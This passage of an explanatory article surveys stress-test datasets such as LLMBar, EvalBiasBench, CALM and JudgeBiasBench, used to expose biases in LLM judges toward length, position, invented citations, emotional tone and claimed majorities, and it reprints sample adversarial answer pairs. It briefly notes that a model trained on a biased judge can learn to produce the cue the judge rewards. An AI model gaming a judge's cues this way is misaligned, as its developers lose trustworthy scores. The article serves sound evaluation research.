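# Stress-test datasets for finding hidden biases in LLM judges

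## What LLM judges are and why ordinary test data can hide their biases

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other language models. A developer gives it a prompt and a rubric that describes a good answer, and the judge either scores an answer or picks the better of two. The practice took hold in 2023. Chat assistants had begun to answer open-ended questions that have no answer key, and paying people to read every answer was slow and costly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes LLM judging as the dominant way of evaluating language models today.

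A judge's verdict can depend on cues, which are features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length or its place in the prompt. Developers normally test a judge on a held-out set of labelled examples from ordinary use, which they set aside to estimate how often the judge is right. Such a set can miss a dependence on cues almost entirely, so researchers also curate stress sets to make suspected biases visible.

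### What a judge receives and returns

The basic formats come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer but can miss small differences. In either format, the developer can add a reference solution. In a small test on mathematics questions in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem itself and then saw its own solution as a reference.

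*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) represents the input of a pairwise judge as a tuple (q, r_A, r_B, p, θ): the question, the two responses, the prompt template, and settings such as the model and the order of the answers. The prompt is part of the judge, since replacing one template with another of the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tried.

A reward model is a judge trained to output a single number for an answer. Reward models are used mostly to train other models, though prompted judges are now used for this too. In the reinforcement learning set-up of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model writes several responses to each query, a judge scores them, and training favours the responses that scored above the others in their group. Judges are also used to clean data. *DKL* (2026) describes a judge that rated question-and-answer pairs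 from 1 to 10; the researchers discarded everything below 10, which cut one collection from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. Software teams use judges for regression testing, which checks whether a change to a product has made its answers worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judges for regression testing and triage, but not as a replacement for human review. Healthcare research still uses judges mostly for evaluation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 37 studies that used judges only to assess outputs, nine that used them within multi-agent systems, and three that used them in reinforcement learning.

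How much harm a bias does depends on how the judge is used. A biased judge ranks some models wrongly on a leaderboard, and a model trained on its scores can learn to produce the cue that the judge rewards.

### How developers check a judge

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Annotators and the judge label the same sample, and the developer divides the number of identical verdicts by the number of items, a formula given in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). Zheng and colleagues had 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, vote on answers to the 80 questions of their MT-Bench test. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with these experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The conclusion that a judge could stand in for a person rested largely on that comparison.

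Developers still reason in the same way. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves, and cites this as support for using the judge at scale. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, reports 94% agreement on 138 responses. The researchers labelled the responses without seeing the judge's output but then re-examined every disagreement, so the final labels are not wholly independent of the judge. When a judge gives scores, developers use rank correlation instead of agreement. The correlation can be modest. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the correlation with averaged human ratings was 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was.

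Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same label, and p_e is the share on which they would match by luck alone. With two equally common labels, p_e is 0.5, so 85% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a larger drop on MT-Bench, from about 85% agreement to a kappa of about 0.48. Their agreement figure leaves out items that humans called ties, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

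A judge's agreement with the labels depends on which items are in the sample, and no correction for chance removes that dependence. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two models being compared widened. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, they matched the label 65% to 96% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher than MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench (84% against 83%) but far lower on JudgeBench (66% against 87%).

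### Bias, judgment error and noise

A judge can be wrong for quite different reasons, and a single agreement figure mixes them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate two of them formally. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of responses R and a judgment context C. Let Q stand for how well each response does the task. Ideally the verdict depends on nothing else:

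J(I, R, C) = f(Q)

In practice each response also has attributes Z that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length or formatting, and the context may carry hints of its own. The verdict is then

J(I, R, C) = f(Q, Z, C)

Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C changes and Q stays the same. A judgment error is a failure to estimate Q because the judge lacks knowledge or reasons poorly. In their example of an error, the question is "What is the square root of 36?" One answer gives 6, and the other gives 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that picks 7 has got the arithmetic wrong. But if the judge correctly picks 6, then switches to 7 when that answer cites an invented textbook, the switch points to bias, because the arithmetic has not changed.

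Zhou and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks listed errors of the first sort as biases. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters in practice because a reference solution may correct an arithmetic mistake but do little about a preference for citations. The two are harder to separate in a real judge than in the formula, though. A judge that cannot work out which answer is correct has little besides the cues to go on, so weak knowledge and bias may well appear on the same items.

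The context C is easy to overlook because it lies outside the answers. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case in which the judge could use tools to inspect the work it graded. An AI agent had moved a database, and two copies of the judge both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The copy that had also read a false note from an "expert" pre-screening scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. Labels on the answers can also sway a judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tags responses as coming from a human, a language model or an expert, and holds that a faithful judge should either ignore such tags or openly acknowledge their influence.

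Noise is variation between runs when nothing about the item has changed. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each across 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes inconsistent verdicts more likely. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the 13.6% may come from position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears.

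Repeating a judgment reduces noise but not bias. In the same data, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time on average. But a judge that always chose the first answer would be useless despite being perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found milder cases in Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gave nearly the same verdicts on every run (a reliability above 0.95), yet the share of wins for the first position differed from one half by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a related result for juries in which one model votes several times. The errors of Qwen3 jurors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so the jurors, and therefore the majority, mostly went wrong on the same items.

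### How a good score can hide a bias

A held-out set might contain 1,000 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 800 of them, which is plausible because fuller answers often are better, and the shorter answer is better in the other 200. These 200 are conflict pairs, meaning that the worse answer has the attractive cue, in this case length. Judge A is right on 85% of the pairs in each group. Judge B favors longer answers and is right on 95% of the first group and 45% of the second.

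| Pairs | Number | Judge A right | Judge B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 800 | 680 (85%) | 760 (95%) |
| Shorter answer is better (conflict pairs) | 200 | 170 (85%) | 90 (45%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

The overall scores are identical because Judge B's preference for longer answers gains it 80 correct verdicts in the large group, where length and quality go together, and loses it 80 in the small group. The score is a weighted average, 0.8a + 0.2c, where a is accuracy on the ordinary pairs and c is accuracy on the conflict pairs, so many combinations give the same total. A judge that got all 800 ordinary pairs right could fail on 150 of the 200 conflict pairs and still reach 85%. A rule that picked the longer answer without reading either would score 80%. Judges A and B tie only when conflict pairs make up a fifth of the set.

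Judges with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data can differ in how much misleading cues affect them. Zhou and colleagues report two reward models that were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of ordinary pairs. After the researchers added misleading cues, the first lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 11.4%.

Splitting the held-out set by length can reveal a length bias and is worth doing. But a developer can only run such a check on a cue they already suspect, and the set has to contain enough conflict pairs. If a cue goes against quality in only one pair out of fifty, a labelled sample of 138 will hold about three such pairs, which is too few to support a conclusion. A low score on conflict pairs is also not yet proof of bias in the formal sense. The 200 pairs might simply be harder, for example because the longer answer hides a subtle mistake. Judge A's steady 85% on the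 same pairs is evidence against that here, but the clean test is to change the cue and hold Q fixed.

Correlations on ordinary data have the same problem. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was close to zero (under 0.011) for all 21 judges. This is encouraging compared with the strong length effects reported in 2023. But the result covers only one rubric and one ordinary mix of pairs, in which length and quality vary together, so it doesn't show how the same judges behave on conflict pairs.

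### When the labels are a matter of taste

The example assumed that the labels are correct, which was doubtful in early preference sets. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that human annotators agreed only 66% of the time in one widely used set and 63% in another, and argued that many of the pairs had no objectively better answer. On their own set, which they filtered for objective differences, two experts agreed 94% of the time.

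The two low figures have different baselines for guessing. The 66% comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compared one crowdworker with the majority of three others on a choice between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. The 63% comes from MT-Bench and counts ties as a third option, so guessing gives 33%, not the 50% that Zeng and colleagues set beside it. Without ties, the MT-Bench figure is 81%. The AlpacaFarm labels were therefore weak, but the MT-Bench labels were better than the comparison suggests.

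With labels like these, a judge's mistakes are hard to distinguish from an annotator's taste. The simulated annotator in AlpacaFarm agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, which was enough to count as matching a human annotator. When Zheng and colleagues showed annotators a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked for a preference often give one without having a settled view, and that high agreement between judge and human is meaningless in those cases.

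The problem is worse when annotators share the judge's bias. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers and their simulated annotators both preferred longer answers. In the 1,000-pair example, annotators might wrongly mark the longer answer as better in 100 of the 200 conflict pairs, independently of what either judge would say. Judge A, which usually picks the shorter answer in those pairs, would then get credit for 780 verdicts in total, and Judge B would get credit for 860. Instead of tying on the held-out set, the biased judge would lead 86% to 78%, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make that lead look more certain.

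### Earlier tests in language processing

Researchers found that ordinary test data can hide a model's biases before LLM judges existed. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. A simple shortcut for this task is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In the standard training data, this shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong answer for 261. Their test set, HANS, included many cases where the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. Four models that did well on the ordinary test set mostly scored under 10% on such cases, where guessing would give 50%.

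Two methods from 2020 made the approach general. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, which changes an input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or move it in a known direction. Swapping place names in tweets about airlines should not have changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment model, but it did in 20.8% of tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits that usually change the correct label, and performance fell by up to 25%. They warned that such sets can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a model is sound. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the automatic metrics that scored generated text before LLM judges took over much of that work.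 It tested 25 metrics with 34 kinds of edit, and for several of the edits the metrics' scores did not change as human scores did.

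## Hand-checked pairs in which the worse answer looks better

LLMBar (Zeng et al., 2023) applied this kind of test to LLM judges. It has 419 items, each with an instruction, two answers and a gold label for the answer that follows the instruction better. The 319 adversarial items are deliberately built conflict pairs, in which the worse answer departs from the instruction but usually looks better, for example because it is more polished or detailed. The other 100 natural items come from existing preference data and show how the same judge does on pairs that weren't designed to mislead it. The set covers only instruction following, because people can usually agree on whether an answer did what the instruction asked.

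Even the natural pairs needed a lot of editing. The researchers drew them from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², a pool of 15 older preference sets, then repaired or threw out every pair without an objectively better answer. In one discarded pair, the task was to write a yes-or-no question. The answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the lunch question was originally labeled as better. In another pair, the task was to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence, and the other had the snow covered with trees. The researchers reworded the instruction to specify a syntactic inversion and replaced the second answer with "Covered with snow were the trees." The natural set is therefore cleaner than ordinary held-out data, and judges probably score higher on it than they would on unedited pairs.

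### Four ways to make a misleading answer

The largest adversarial group, with 134 pairs, relies on a neighbouring instruction. The researchers start from an instruction I in a public dataset and search the same dataset for the most similar instruction that is still clearly different:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in the dataset with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the instructions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The threshold ε rules out near-duplicates. A weak model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, answers I. The misleading answer is the dataset's answer to I′, which came from a stronger model or a person. It tends to be better written but answers a different question.

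For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 was prompted to write a neighbouring instruction whose correct answer would look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original without being one. ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5, answered the new instruction. For example, GPT-4 changed a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry" to ask about "bigger fish to fry". Its rewrites mostly swapped one phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than those from the search.

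In 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the misleading answer directly, after being prompted to sound right while being unhelpful. Most of its attempts failed because they were either correct or plainly absurd, such as an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 in which the number 4 plays hide and seek. Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when it judges these pairs, since it wrote the worse answers.

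The researchers wrote the remaining 46 pairs themselves. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer is a single sentence saying there was an independence referendum. The worse one is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

### Filtering and checking the pairs

The candidates then went through adversarial filtering, which removes items that are easy for a chosen model. Four judges from AlpacaFarm, all running on ChatGPT, compared the two answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. The researchers dropped a pair if five or more verdicts favoured the intended answer. They read every surviving pair and corrected or discarded those with a doubtful label.

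An item about a cube went through all of these steps. The original instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and its neighbour in the dataset asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA answered the first with "144". The dataset's answer to the second describes the general method and ends with the formula 6s². It looks more helpful than a bare number, but it is the worse answer in the pair because it never gives the area. The pair passed the filter. When the researchers read it, they noticed that 144 is wrong, since 6 × 4² = 96, and changed the gold answer to "96".

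The ChatGPT judges had good reason to reject 144, but their verdicts are little evidence of whether they would also have rejected 96. This kind of filter selects pairs where the intended answer contains a mistake, as well as pairs where the other answer has attractive cues. Without the manual check, this pair would have entered the set with an indefensible label.

### How the judges of 2023 scored

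Zeng and colleagues ran each judge on every pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pairs | Number | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Neighbouring instruction | 134 | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 instruction | 92 | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 unhelpful output | 47 | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0% | 83.7% |
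| Adversarial, average of the four groups | 319 | 73.1% | 82.8% |

The adversarial average weights each group equally, regardless of size. If every pair is weighted equally instead, GPT-4 scores about 71% with the plain prompt and 84% with the best one, so the best prompt helped slightly more than the published averages suggest.

Weaker judges did far worse. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT was right on 79.0% of natural pairs and 32.0% of adversarial ones. Its adversarial score is low partly because the filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. But Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was not used in the filtering, scored almost the same (77.0% and 32.6%), so the answers did not mislead only ChatGPT. Two reward models from AlpacaFarm scored 31.1% and 38.0% on the adversarial pairs.

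Zeng and colleagues compare these scores with a human agreement rate of 95%. Two team members who had not curated the set independently labelled 60 adversarial pairs and agreed on 57. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. It also measures agreement between two people, whereas the judges' scores measure agreement with the gold label. GPT-4 was clearly behind the experts with the plain prompt, but the remaining gap at 82.8% is less certain than it appears from the two figures.

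The best prompt added explicit rules for judging, had GPT-4 write up to three questions specific to the instruction (such as whether an answer gives exactly three tips), and had it write its own answer as a reference. The rules alone raised the adversarial score from 73.1% to 80.8%, which is most of the best prompt's gain. With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered the score to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favoured the polished answer even more strongly.

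The plain prompt asked only for the "best" output, while the rules told the judge to put following the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and to mark down answers that contain more than the instruction asks for. Some of GPT-4's earlier mistakes may have come from interpreting "best" differently rather than from a bias. Developers who see a low score on a set like this should first check that their judge's rubric states the criterion behind the gold labels.

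In a side experiment, the researchers tried tasks that were harder for GPT-4 itself. On two-digit additions in base 9, GPT-4 with the rules picked the correct sum only 21.3% of the time. When it also wrote its own questions and reference answer, it scored 93.5%, so the base-9 failures look like judgment errors. These two steps helped much less when the instruction constrained the wording and the better-written answer broke that constraint, with accuracy rising from 46.6% to 55.6%. A reference is less useful when many different answers would satisfy the instruction.

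### Sorting the failures by cause

A wrong verdict on LLMBar doesn't show which cue caused the error. The worse Catalonia answer, for instance, is longer, more detailed and more formal than the better one. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such causes in *OffsetBias* with EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs grouped by suspected bias.

The researchers looked for biases in four steps. First they ran six judges, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, on existing test sets such as LLMBar. Then they read the wrong verdicts and proposed a pattern that might explain them. Next they collected or wrote more pairs with the same pattern. Finally, they counted the pattern as a bias if the judges consistently did worse on these pairs, and rejected it if most judges did not.

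The appendix includes three of the rejected ideas. One was that judges prefer bullet points. Another was that they prefer answers that repeat the question's words, suggested by a pair in which a judge chose a full sentence giving 30 over "15cm²", the correct area of a triangle. The third was that they prefer a friendly tone, suggested by a pair in which an answer that opened with "Sure!" and then incorrectly sorted a list of fruit beat a correct one. Publishing these ideas is useful because it shows that the procedure could rule out a plausible explanation.

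Six types survived. The table gives the accuracy of three judges, again averaged over both orders.

| Suspected bias | What the worse answer does | Pairs | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Runs much longer | 17 | 20.6% | 61.8% | 91.2% |
| Concreteness | Adds citations, figures or technical terms | 14 | 60.7% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| Empty reference | Makes up content for a text that the user forgot to supply | 13 | 30.8% | 65.4% | 50.0% |
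| Content continuation | Continues the supplied text instead of doing the task | 12 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the supplied text | 12 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| Familiar knowledge | States a well-known fact or idiom instead of what the user asked for | 12 | 45.8% | 75.0% | 95.8% |
| All | | 80 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 86.9% |

In one concreteness item, the question is whether exercise is good for mental health. The better answer says in general terms that it can help. The worse answer cites a 2019 study and claims that 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week can cure symptoms. GPT-3.5 chose the worse answer, and GPT-4o did not.

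GPT-4o made 21 mistakes in 160 verdicts, and 13 of them were on the empty reference pairs. It was right 94% of the time on the other pairs. In an empty reference pair, the user might, for example, ask for a summary without attaching any text. The better answer asks for the text or says that it is missing, and the worse one summarises an imaginary text. Llama 3 70B, a weaker judge overall, did better than GPT-4o on this group. But the group has only 13 pairs, so GPT-4o's score of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 74%. The result is a good reason to write more pairs of this kind, but there are too few pairs here to rank the two models.

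Differences in length could have confounded the results for the other groups, so Park and colleagues measured how large a difference must be to affect a judge. They trained a judge from Llama 3 8B on about 268,000 human preference records, ran it on LLMBar, and grouped the pairs by the length of the worse answer divided by the length of the better one. The judge's accuracy fell noticeably once this ratio passed 2.0. In the 63 pairs outside the length group, they therefore edited the answers until neither was more than twice as long as the other. Zhou and colleagues later adopted the same limit in their benchmark. This limit is a rule of thumb because it comes from one small judge on one test set. Another judge might react to an answer that is only 50% longer. The pairs with very long worse answers may also have been harder for other reasons.

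Park and colleagues built the set partly from the pairs that had confirmed each bias, so judges that took part in the search, such as Llama 3 70B, were likely to score badly on it. Some of its bias types are also close to the line Zhou and colleagues draw between bias and judgment error, so a low score may not always show bias. For example, a judge that rewards an answer to a nested question may have misread which question it was supposed to consider.

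### Where newer judges stand

In tests by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 79.0% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 96.5% on its natural ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges, most of them from 2025, on 200 LLMBar pairs. With a minimal prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 83.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80.0%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 74.0%, GPT-4o on 73.4% and Llama 3.3 70B on 66.5%. Soumik's scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Soumik let the judges declare a tie and counted every tie as a mistake, which lowers the scores. Soumik also describes all 419 LLMBar pairs as adversarial, so the sample may include some of the easier natural pairs, which would raise the scores.

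Reasoning before the verdict now seems to help, or at least not to hurt. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis first, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 74.0% to 87.0% and GPT-4o from 73.4% to 76.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 83.5%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) likewise found that models in a "thinking" mode were less affected by an answer's length or position than models that answered at once. The 2023 result on reasoning therefore seems specific to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and developers should not assume it applies to current judges.

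LLMBar is still hard for small judges. *VERA* (2026) trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters and scored them as Zeng and colleagues had, averaging over both answer orders and the four adversarial groups. The judges scored 65.0% and 70.2%, below the 73.1% that GPT-4 scored with a plain prompt three years earlier. Training data can raise scores, though. An 8-billion-parameter judge that Park and colleagues trained partly on pairs in the style of LLMBar had already scored 76.3% in 2024.

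The set also still ranks judges sensibly over a wide range of ability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the adversarial pairs, from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat. It compared their error rates with how often each model contradicted itself after swapping the two answers, a measure that needs no gold labels. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80. However, much of that could come from the gap between the weakest and strongest models, and Feng and colleagues call the quality differences in LLMBar coarse.

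Reward models have improved most. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models from 2024, takes most of its "Chat-Hard" category from LLMBar, including its natural pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 89.7% on that category for a new reward model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 76.1% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes RewardBench as a whole as no longer relevant for the best reward models, since the top scores exceed 95%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder replacement on which leading reward models again struggle with instruction following, mathematics and factual accuracy.

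LLMBar does little to distinguish the strongest judges from one another. On 200 pairs, a score near 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro is seven pairs. Using all 319 adversarial pairs narrows the margin only to about four points. If experts disagree on one pair in twenty, a judge that scores above 90% may also be losing some of its remaining points on debatable labels. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are probably even closer to the limit set by disagreement over labels.

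EvalBiasBench leaves even less room for improvement, because GPT-4o already had only 21 of 160 verdicts left to improve on in 2024. Zhou and colleagues built a larger set to test newer models on one of its six bias types, concreteness. Adding the concreteness cue overturned 45.5% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts but only 1.7% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. An old stress set is still useful for choosing a small or cheap judge, but a frontier model's high score on it mostly confirms that the model avoids the errors earlier models made.

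### What hand-checking buys and what it costs

The main benefit is that the labels do not depend on taste, so a developer can treat most wrong verdicts as real mistakes. Reading every pair also catches errors such as the 144 in the cube item.

Some labels remain debatable even after checking. The gold answer to the "smaller fish to fry" question says the phrase means doing smaller tasks first. The worse answer correctly explains the established idiom, "bigger fish to fry", and a judge could reasonably suppose that the user had misremembered it. Another item asks for a sentence that reflects the order of the numbers 1 to 8. The gold answer says that the numbers were counted in ascending order, and the worse answer says that the sequence runs from smallest to largest. This item belongs to the GPT-4 unhelpful output group, the only group in which the best prompt did worse than the plain one.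 The group has 47 pairs, so a few debatable labels would matter.

The most obvious drawback of these datasets is their small size. A team can check a few hundred pairs by hand, but not tens of thousands. With 80 pairs divided among six biases, a single pair changes the score for its bias by six to eight points. Park and colleagues recommend their set only as a supporting benchmark. They add that people wrote some of the deceptive answers by hand and that real models may rarely produce similar ones.

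The other drawback is that a hand-checked set reflects its creators' idea of what misleads a judge. Zeng and colleagues looked for polish and detail, and Park and colleagues looked for patterns in the mistakes of six judges from 2023 and 2024. Park and colleagues rejected the idea of a bias towards bullet points, but when Soumik gave newer judges the same content in markdown and in plain prose, four of the five strongly preferred the markdown. These findings can both be true, since a preference for formatting may decide between equal answers but be too weak to outweigh an error. Still, a developer who relied on EvalBiasBench would miss that preference, because no group of pairs in the set tests for it.

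## Controlled edits that add a misleading cue

Controlled edits help show why a judge chose the wrong answer, whereas a hand-checked pair usually shows only that it did. A researcher takes a pair with a clear better answer, adds one cue that should not affect the verdict, and compares the judge's verdicts before and after. Language models can make these edits cheaply, so the datasets can run to thousands of items. For the comparison to be valid, the edit must add only the cue, and the better answer must remain better.

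### CALM and its robustness rate

CALM tests for twelve suspected biases and set a pattern that later studies followed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the published version, which followed a first version released in October 2024. GPT-4o rewrote the answers from written instructions, such as to lengthen an answer without going beyond its original scope.

In one item, the task is to compute the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). Both answers correctly give 11, and Ye and colleagues treat answer A as the better one. To test for authority bias, they used GPT-4o to add a citation of an invented textbook, *Understanding Basic Arithmetic*, to answer B. To test for verbosity bias, they used it to expand answer B into a chatty monologue that includes "ya know?". In both cases the judge should still pick A. The example also shows how hard it is to change only one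 thing, because the long version of B is slangier as well as longer. A judge biased toward long answers might still reject it for its tone.

The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit:

RR = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the verdict on the original item, ŷᵢ is the verdict on the edited one, and 1[…] is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also ran each judge a second time on the unedited items. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that matched across those two runs, and it shows how often a verdict changes by chance.

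Nine of the twelve biases are measured this way, with an edit and a robustness rate. The table gives the rates for two of the six judges.

| Bias | What the edit does | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Lengthens an answer | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| Fallacy oversight | Puts faulty reasoning into an answer | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Sentiment | Gives an answer an emotional tone | 0.699 | 0.660 |
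| *Fact pairs, no edit* | | *0.998* | *0.999* |
| Position | Swaps the two answers | 0.776 | 0.832 |
| Compassion fade | Names well-known models as the sources | 0.868 | 0.875 |
| Bandwagon | Claims that most people prefer one answer | 0.791 | 0.610 |
| Authority | Adds an invented citation | 0.787 | 0.865 |
| Distraction | Adds an irrelevant detail, such as a love of pasta | 0.790 | 0.878 |
| Diversity | Attributes an answer to a member of a social group | 0.814 | 0.914 |
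| *Preference pairs, no edit* | | *0.925* | *0.915* |

The first three edits use questions from mathematics and science, for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote a good answer and a weaker one. The other six use pairs from existing preference datasets. The remaining three biases concern reasoning before the verdict, a model's scores for its own answers, and whether the judge knows that an answer was revised.

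The unedited rows provide a baseline for the others. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on unedited fact pairs, so the emotional tone must have caused nearly all of the changes in the sentiment test, where it changed 30% of its verdicts. It changed 21% of its verdicts after an invented citation was added, but it also changed 7.5% on unedited preference pairs. Ye and colleagues suggest that biases are stronger on preference pairs because the two answers are closer in quality, though sentiment is an obvious exception.

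Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust judge overall but changed 39% of its verdicts when told what the majority preferred. The size of the claimed majority made little difference. An invented web address swayed judges less than an invented book or quotation. When the order of three or four answers changed, most judges kept their verdict less than half the time.

The robustness rate uses no gold label, so a judge that is wrong both before and after the edit counts as robust. The rate also doesn't show whether the cue made the judge favor the answer containing it or mark that answer down.

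The second weakness matters a good deal in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026), which reused the nine edits. The study compared three diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once, with three standard models, which write one token after another. Average robustness was lowest for authority (0.71) and sentiment (0.72). But when an invented citation changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the answer with the citation 89% of the time. When an emotional rewrite changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the rewritten answer 97% of the time. In these judges the "authority bias" is mostly a tendency to penalise dubious citations, which may not be a bias at all, since an invented source is a real fault. Ye and colleagues had described a judge that openly favoured answers with fake citations, so the direction may have changed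 between model generations.

Casu and colleagues also show how much noise can distort a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average robustness of the six judges, 0.742, and Google's DiffusionGemma had the highest, 0.879. But on unedited items, Haiku repeated its own verdict only 80.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for DiffusionGemma. Subtracting robustness from these baselines suggests that the edits lowered Haiku's consistency by about 6.5 points and DiffusionGemma's by about 9. These estimates are rough because random changes can cancel out changes caused by the cue, and because Casu and colleagues counted a changed verdict as a success in the fallacy oversight test, where the better answer acquires a flaw. Even so, most of Haiku's apparent weakness is inconsistency rather than a response to the cues.

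### How JudgeBiasBench adds its cues

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure bias separately from judgment error, so every item has a gold label. They drew 500 pairs for each of 12 biases from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of answer pairs with human preference labels. The biases fall into four groups, which differ in how the cue is added to the item.

Seven biases concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one. For example, a wrong answer stating that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 might begin with "Undoubtedly", while the correct answer loses any such emphasis. Editing both answers strengthens the contrast, but either edit could be the reason a judge changes its verdict.

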